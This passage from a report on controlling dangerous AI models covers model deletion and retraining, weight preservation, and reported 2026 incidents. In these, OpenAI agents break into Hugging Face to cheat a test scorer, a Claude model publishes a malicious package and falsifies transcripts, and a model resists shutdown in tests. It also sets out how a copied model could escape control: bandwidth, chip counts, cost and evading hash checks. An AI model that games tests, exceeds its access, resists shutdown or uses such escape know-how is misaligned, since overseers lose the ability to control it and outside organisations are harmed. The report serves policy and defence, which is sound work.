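A developer that completely deletes a model still has the training data, the code and employees who know what worked. How long it would take to train an equivalent model depends on its chips and on how much methods have improved. Repeating the 29-day run on the same chips a year later would take about ten days if better methods had cut the compute needed to a third, and about five days if they had cut it to a sixth. Without better methods, a run of 10^27 FLOP would take 38 days on the largest site.

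The developer would then have to repeat post-training and testing. The original work might have taken many months, much of it spent finding out which methods worked. A developer that kept its examples, tasks and settings could probably repeat the work in a few weeks to three months. On these assumptions, the developer could replace a deleted frontier model in roughly one to four months. It would take longer if the developer had to rent chips or take them from paying customers. The new weights would differ from the old ones, but the model could still be equivalent.

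Everalbum closed its Ever app in August 2020 and released a replacement face-recognition model, trained without Ever's data, the next month. This was four months before the FTC announced its complaint. The FTC's deletion order still achieved its purpose, which was to stop the company from profiting from data it shouldn't have used, so a replacement trained on lawful data was acceptable. If a government orders a model deleted because it can help make a weapon, an equivalent replacement defeats the purpose, whatever data it was trained on. The order would need to prohibit retraining as well.

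Deletion has one advantage over other late measures. To get the model back, the developer has to start another large training run, which a regulator can look for and stop before completion. The regulator will also know what such a run can produce, which it didn't know the first time, but so will the developer's competitors.

Later models are harder to deal with. The developer may have trained its next model partly on the deleted model's answers, or used the deleted model to grade the new one's work. An order to delete every such descendant might destroy most of a company's products, including harmless ones, but exempting them all might leave the dangerous ability in use in another model. Testing each descendant for the ability and deleting those that have it would be more sensible. But the tests might miss something, particularly an unintended habit like the one that student models picked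 up in the experiment on subliminal transfer.

Ordering the developer to delete its code and data too would delay retraining, perhaps by many months. It would also destroy work with legitimate uses. Much of the data would still be available on the web, and employees would still know how they built the model.

### Reasons to keep the weights

In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it releases or uses significantly inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. Its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* gives four reasons, including that some users value a particular model and that researchers need old models to compare with new ones. A much more speculative reason is that models might have morally relevant preferences about being replaced.

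The remaining reason is safety. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued against being taken offline, and it misbehaved when it had no other way to prevent this. Anthropic hopes that models will be less likely to act this way if retirement is less final. Häggström rejects this argument, writing that if people have to adopt a policy to avoid provoking an AI, they shouldn't have built and deployed it.

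He accepts that the four reasons make a considerable case for preservation, but thinks Anthropic has overlooked a strong reason against it. Developers often discover new abilities in a model months after its release. If one of these turned out to be extremely dangerous, keeping the weights would be risky, because somebody could steal them or an AI system could copy them out of the company. He thinks Anthropic should break its promise in that case, and because he finds the scenario plausible, he thinks the company shouldn't have made the promise. The published promise has no exception for dangerous models.

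After an incident, investigators may need the weights so they can run the model again and find out whether a fault in its training, a change to its safeguards or an instruction from a user caused the harm. A company that deleted the model immediately could destroy evidence against itself. The FTC's order allowed for this kind of conflict by letting Everalbum keep material that a government agency had requested or that the law required it to keep, as long as it described what it was keeping and why. Everalbum had to destroy the material within 30 days after the duty to keep it ended. If a thief already had the weights, defenders would also need a copy to study what the stolen model could do.

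A reader of Häggström's post suggested keeping a dangerous model offline in a high-security facility, where researchers could study it until a fixed deletion date. This seems better than either promising to keep every model or deleting a dangerous one immediately. The researchers would need only a small cluster with no outside connection, and several people could each hold part of the decryption key, so no single employee could take a usable copy.

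Whether keeping even that copy is worth the risk depends on who might obtain it. Deletion delays a company with 100,000 chips by only a few months, because it can train the model again. Deletion gives far more protection against a small group that could run stolen weights but could not afford to train such a model itself.

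## Stopping copies outside the developer's control

People use the word "escape" for two different events. In the first, an agent acts on outside computers while its weights stay on the developer's servers. Those servers compute every decision the agent makes, so the developer can stop it everywhere by switching them off. In the second, a thief or the agent itself copies the weights to chips the developer doesn't control. That copy keeps working even if the developer deletes all of its own copies.

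### The July attack on Hugging Face

The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on OpenAI's own servers throughout. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which draws on six days at the company, reports that about 1,200 agents were exchanging messages even though OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them took part in the attack, mainly to learn how a cybersecurity test scored its answers so that they could cheat. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On OpenAI's own systems, they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for a security monitoring tool.

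This timeline combines the technical report that OpenAI published in August with the findings of Wijk and colleagues:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff advise that the test can continue |
| 5 July | OpenAI takes a compromised internal system offline; cyber tests resume two days later |
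| 8 July | Agents regain access to the internet |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's servers |
| 13 July | Hugging Face locks out the agents that are still active |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to begin stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the attack |
| 23 July | OpenAI reports that it has shut down the main model's family and locked its weights |
| 29 July | OpenAI shuts down one more checkpoint from the same family |

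Eleven days passed between the agents' return to the internet and the alert that led OpenAI to stop them. The company had missed earlier chances to do so, partly because the leaders who handled the July response didn't know about the agents' messages. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that the company's current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved the monitoring using what it learned from this attack.

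Hugging Face ended the attack on its own systems six days before OpenAI noticed anything. It did so two days after detecting the intrusion, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. It was also lucky that a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment at about 1:30 am on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues think an unexpected outside process killed them. OpenAI wasn't yet looking for the agents, so the shutdown was probably not a deliberate response.

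Once OpenAI acted, it still needed several days to find everything that was running. It found the last checkpoint, which had little traffic, six days after it thought it had shut down the whole family. The inventory of the model's copies that an auditor would need to confirm deletion would also have made this search easier.

Switching off an agent doesn't undo what it has already done. OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that its agents had created, disabled 311 storage areas the agents had used for messages, and began rebuilding an entire cluster. Hugging Face rebuilt the compromised servers and replaced its credentials, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. Hugging Face found no evidence that the agents had tampered with public models or datasets, The Record reports. An altered file could have spread to the many people who download models from the site.

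Material left behind by one attack can also help later agents. On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model found keys and code from the earlier activity and used them to regain administrator access to an internal system.

### Anthropic's malicious package

Anthropic took longer to notice what its models had done. Its disclosure of 30 July, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), dates the earliest incident to April, but the company found all three on 23 and 24 July, in a review prompted by OpenAI's announcement. It then told the organisations concerned, and the two it could reach hadn't noticed the intrusions either.

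In one of the tests, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package stayed online for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One of them belonged to a security company. Claude obtained credentials from that system and used them to enter more of the company's infrastructure. PyPI's security systems removed the package automatically, before Anthropic knew it existed.

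Switching off Claude during that hour would not have contained the package, because other computers could still have downloaded it. Removing the package from PyPI did not clean the 15 systems that had already run it. The package was not a copy of Claude, though, and without the model to direct it, a program of this kind can do only what it was already coded to do. Ordinary security tools can often find and remove such a program.

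In another incident, an internal research model concluded that its target was real and stopped the attack without being told to. The older Claude Opus 4.7 had continued after recognising that its target was real. Anthropic warns against inferring a trend from three isolated cases, and a developer can't rely on an agent to end its own attack.

### Whether any weights left

There is no public evidence that weights left either company. Anthropic states that Claude did not copy itself out in any of the three incidents. The company's tests ran on separate infrastructure with no access to its sensitive internal systems, which makes this claim easier to believe.

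The evidence from OpenAI is less complete. Its August summary describes stolen credentials, code and data and mentions no theft of weights, but it doesn't explicitly rule it out. Wijk and colleagues can't settle the question because the period they covered ended on 13 July, six days before the agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. Agents had also falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated. These were small experiments aimed at the automated scorer, but they suggest that a developer should measure outgoing data with equipment its agents can't reach.

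The agents were trying to get better test results, and no one has reported that they tried to copy themselves, so the absence of a theft is weak evidence that they could not have carried one out. Even over a very slow connection of 1 megabyte per second, they would have had almost enough time, because the one-terabyte model used as an example earlier takes 12 days to copy and OpenAI took 11 to notice its agents. OpenAI's staff now have 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. In that time, a 1-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer 225 gigabytes, less than a quarter of the model, while a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer the whole model twice. A fast response to alerts is therefore much more useful when the developer also limits outgoing data.

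Agents might also start a "rogue deployment" inside the company, which METR's *Progress Report* (2026) defines as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge. After examining internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR concluded that agents there plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal one. Ajeya Cotra, who investigated the July attack, expects that by early 2027 frontier agents will be able to establish a persistent one and keep it secret. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), she fears that such agents could then compromise the company's monitoring and recruit newer models. The weights would still be on the company's chips, so shutting down every server would stop the agents. But a company that doesn't know which servers to switch off would have to interrupt its customers too, and it is unlikely to do that on suspicion alone.

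One reader of Cotra's essay asked why OpenAI didn't run its tests on machines with no outside connection. This would be the safest choice for many tests, but agents often need to install software, and Anthropic points out that internet access can make a test more realistic. A developer could copy approved software onto a disconnected cluster in advance, though this would take more preparation and make the results somewhat less realistic.

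### What an independent copy needs

A copy that runs outside the developer's control needs four things. The amounts below are for the same one-terabyte model, and the cost assumes that an H100 rents for $3 an hour.

| Need | Amount | What could prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 1 terabyte | Encryption; limits on outgoing data |
| Chips | At least 13 with 80 gigabytes of memory each; 16 in practice | Checks by cloud providers; controls on chips |
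| Money | About $35,000 a month | Checks on payments |
| Access | An account with a host, or a break-in, and a network connection | The host's own security |

In the earlier example, training the model took 100,000 chips, over 6,000 times as many as the 16 H100s needed to run the copy. Those 16 chips draw about 20 kilowatts before cooling, compared with about 125 megawatts for the training cluster, so monitoring designed for training clusters would miss them. Random inspections wouldn't help either. If the world had 10 million H100s, inspectors would have to examine about 1.7 million to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 16.

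A copy that earned or stole money could rent more chips to run more copies. If the number of copies doubled every month, there would be 64 after six months, on 1,024 chips, and 4,096 after a year, on about 65,500 chips. Somebody would probably notice that many, but by then they might be spread over hundreds of hosts in dozens of countries.

An independent copy also has serious disadvantages. It can't easily improve itself with so few chips, while developers with thousands of times as many keep producing stronger models that defenders can use against it. These disadvantages make a slow takeover by one stolen model less plausible, but they offer little protection against a single act that does great harm, such as helping somebody make a pathogen.

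### Tests of replication

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested models on the separate steps needed to acquire these four things without human help, such as obtaining money and computing power, copying weights and setting up a new copy. Success rates rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years.

These figures may overstate how often a model could replicate itself on the real internet. The institute ran its tests in controlled, simplified settings, and a model that can do each step separately may still fail to do them in sequence. If replication took four steps and each succeeded 60% of the time, only 13% of attempts would succeed. Ten independent attempts would raise the chance of at least one success to 75%, but in reality each failure might alert somebody. The tests also don't measure whether a model would try to replicate without being asked.

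The incidents of 2026 give some evidence from outside the laboratory. OpenAI's agents were very good at gaining access to other organisations' systems and kept working together for days. During the PyPI test, Mythos 5 tried several ways to get money for a phone number, but all of them failed. It then found a free way to continue, but 16 H100s are not available free for months. Its lack of money is only partly reassuring, because a model might instead use somebody else's account or break into a cluster with idle chips.

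### Customer checks and controls on inference

Cloud providers are in the best position to deny chips to an independent copy. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) cites a proposal by Egan and Heim that the American government should require cloud providers to verify the identity of customers who develop advanced AI, as banks must do for their customers. Such checks work best for a few large customers who rent thousands of chips for long periods. A customer who rents 16 chips to run a model is harder to pick out because many ordinary businesses do the same.

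An identity check also verifies who opened an account, but someone else may be using it. OpenAI (2026) reported that its agents had used four accounts on four other services during the Hugging Face attack. People can also defeat these checks, as the fraudulent accounts used to distil Claude showed. Checks would still make it harder to run a stolen model, and they would leave records for investigators. Providers could ask for stronger proof of identity when a customer rents enough memory for a frontier model, although this would burden many legitimate customers.

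A provider could also search its servers for files whose hash matches that of the stolen weights. This would catch a careless thief, but changing a single number in the file produces a different hash. Encryption would hide the weights until the model started running.

Ansari rates 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting a model while it runs. For 15 of them, a major provider already uses some of the technology commercially, but that doesn't show it would withstand an attack. The ratings apply if the organisation running the model cooperates and the user has low or medium capabilities. Ansari considers none of the 20 adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. Controls on the surrounding platform may at least survive fine-tuning, unlike those inside the model.

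The deployer of an independent copy is either a thief or the model itself, and neither has any reason to filter dangerous requests or report suspicious reasoning. The useful controls are therefore those held by others, especially the owner of the chips, who can cut off the power.

Limits built into the chips would reach further. Under the expiring licences described earlier, an unlicensed chip runs at 1% of its normal speed, so a copy would need 1,600 unlicensed chips to match 16 licensed ones. But a copy could rent licensed chips from an ordinary cloud company. To prevent this, the licence would have to depend on which model the chips were running, and checking that would require much closer monitoring. Ansari notes that monitoring each query intrudes on users' privacy more than monitoring each training run does. Smaller models are even harder to control. At half a byte per weight, the example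 model fits on seven chips, and some capable models run on consumer hardware.

Strict limits on who may run a model would also hurt defenders. Hugging Face's security team first tried to use frontier models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded attack events, but the models' safety filters blocked the work, according to The Record. The team then used an open-weight model on its own computers. A rule that prevented small organisations from doing this would have slowed the investigation of the largest known attack by AI agents.

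### Calling on other governments

A copy can run in a country where neither the developer nor its government has authority, so somebody there has to find the chips and switch them off. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a RAND exercise in which participants played the president's senior security advisers responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. In a real attack, the advisers would first have to know whether they were facing a foreign government or AI agents acting without human direction.

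The July attack shows how hard this can be, even between two companies willing to cooperate. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. Three days later, OpenAI found some of Hugging Face's credentials among files its agents had stored. The companies compared what they knew, found the same account in both investigations, and connected the attack to OpenAI's agents that day.

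An incident channel between governments could speed this up if it carried technical details, such as account names, network addresses and hashes of the stolen files. A diplomatic message saying only that something has gone wrong would help much less. Developers may hesitate to share these details with a rival country because they can reveal weaknesses in the developers' defences. A government that stole the weights itself would also have a strong reason to deny having them. Channels are therefore most useful against criminals and autonomous agents, which both governments want to stop.

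Requests to disconnect a copy hosted in another country can also be too slow, since somebody can copy the weights again within hours. Unless both countries have agreed in advance who may order a host to disconnect a customer, the request is likely to arrive after the copy has moved. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND report (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), also recommends prevention, through a strong safety culture and systems that are secure by design.

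### Last resorts

If copies had spread around the world and threatened an imminent catastrophe, governments might consider measures that would otherwise be absurd. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), another RAND paper, examines three that a country could in principle carry out quickly and alone. It could shut down the global internet, explode a nuclear weapon at high altitude so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics, or release a specialised AI to fight the rogue one. None of them is reliable, according to Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025), and all could cause enormous damage.

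An internet shutdown would separate the copies from one another and from their targets. One way to attempt this would be to interfere with the protocols that pass data between the internet's separate networks. 112.ua's *How to kill a rogue AI* reports that a complete shutdown may be practically impossible because so many cables and alternative routes exist. Even if a shutdown worked, each copy would continue running on its own chips. Hospitals, banks and power companies would lose connections they depend on, and so would the people trying to find the copies.

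The electromagnetic pulse would destroy equipment directly. In 1962, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb 250 miles above the Pacific, and the pulse affected electrical systems in Hawaii. To reach chips on several continents, a government would need several explosions over other countries, and any of those countries might take them for the start of a nuclear war. The pulse would also damage power grids and hospitals. Chips in well-shielded buildings might survive, so the government could cause a very large number of deaths without knowing whether it had stopped the AI.

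A specialised AI sounds less destructive, but it would have to enter computers all over the world without their owners' permission, much as the rogue AI had done. Its makers would need to be confident that it could defeat a capable opponent and that they could switch it off afterwards. If they built it during the emergency, they would have little time to test either.

All three measures would have to reach nearly every copy. If a measure had a 99% chance of destroying each of 1,000 copies, ten would survive on average, and any of them could start spreading again. The weights might also remain on an unplugged drive in a shielded room, where neither a shutdown nor a hostile AI could reach them.
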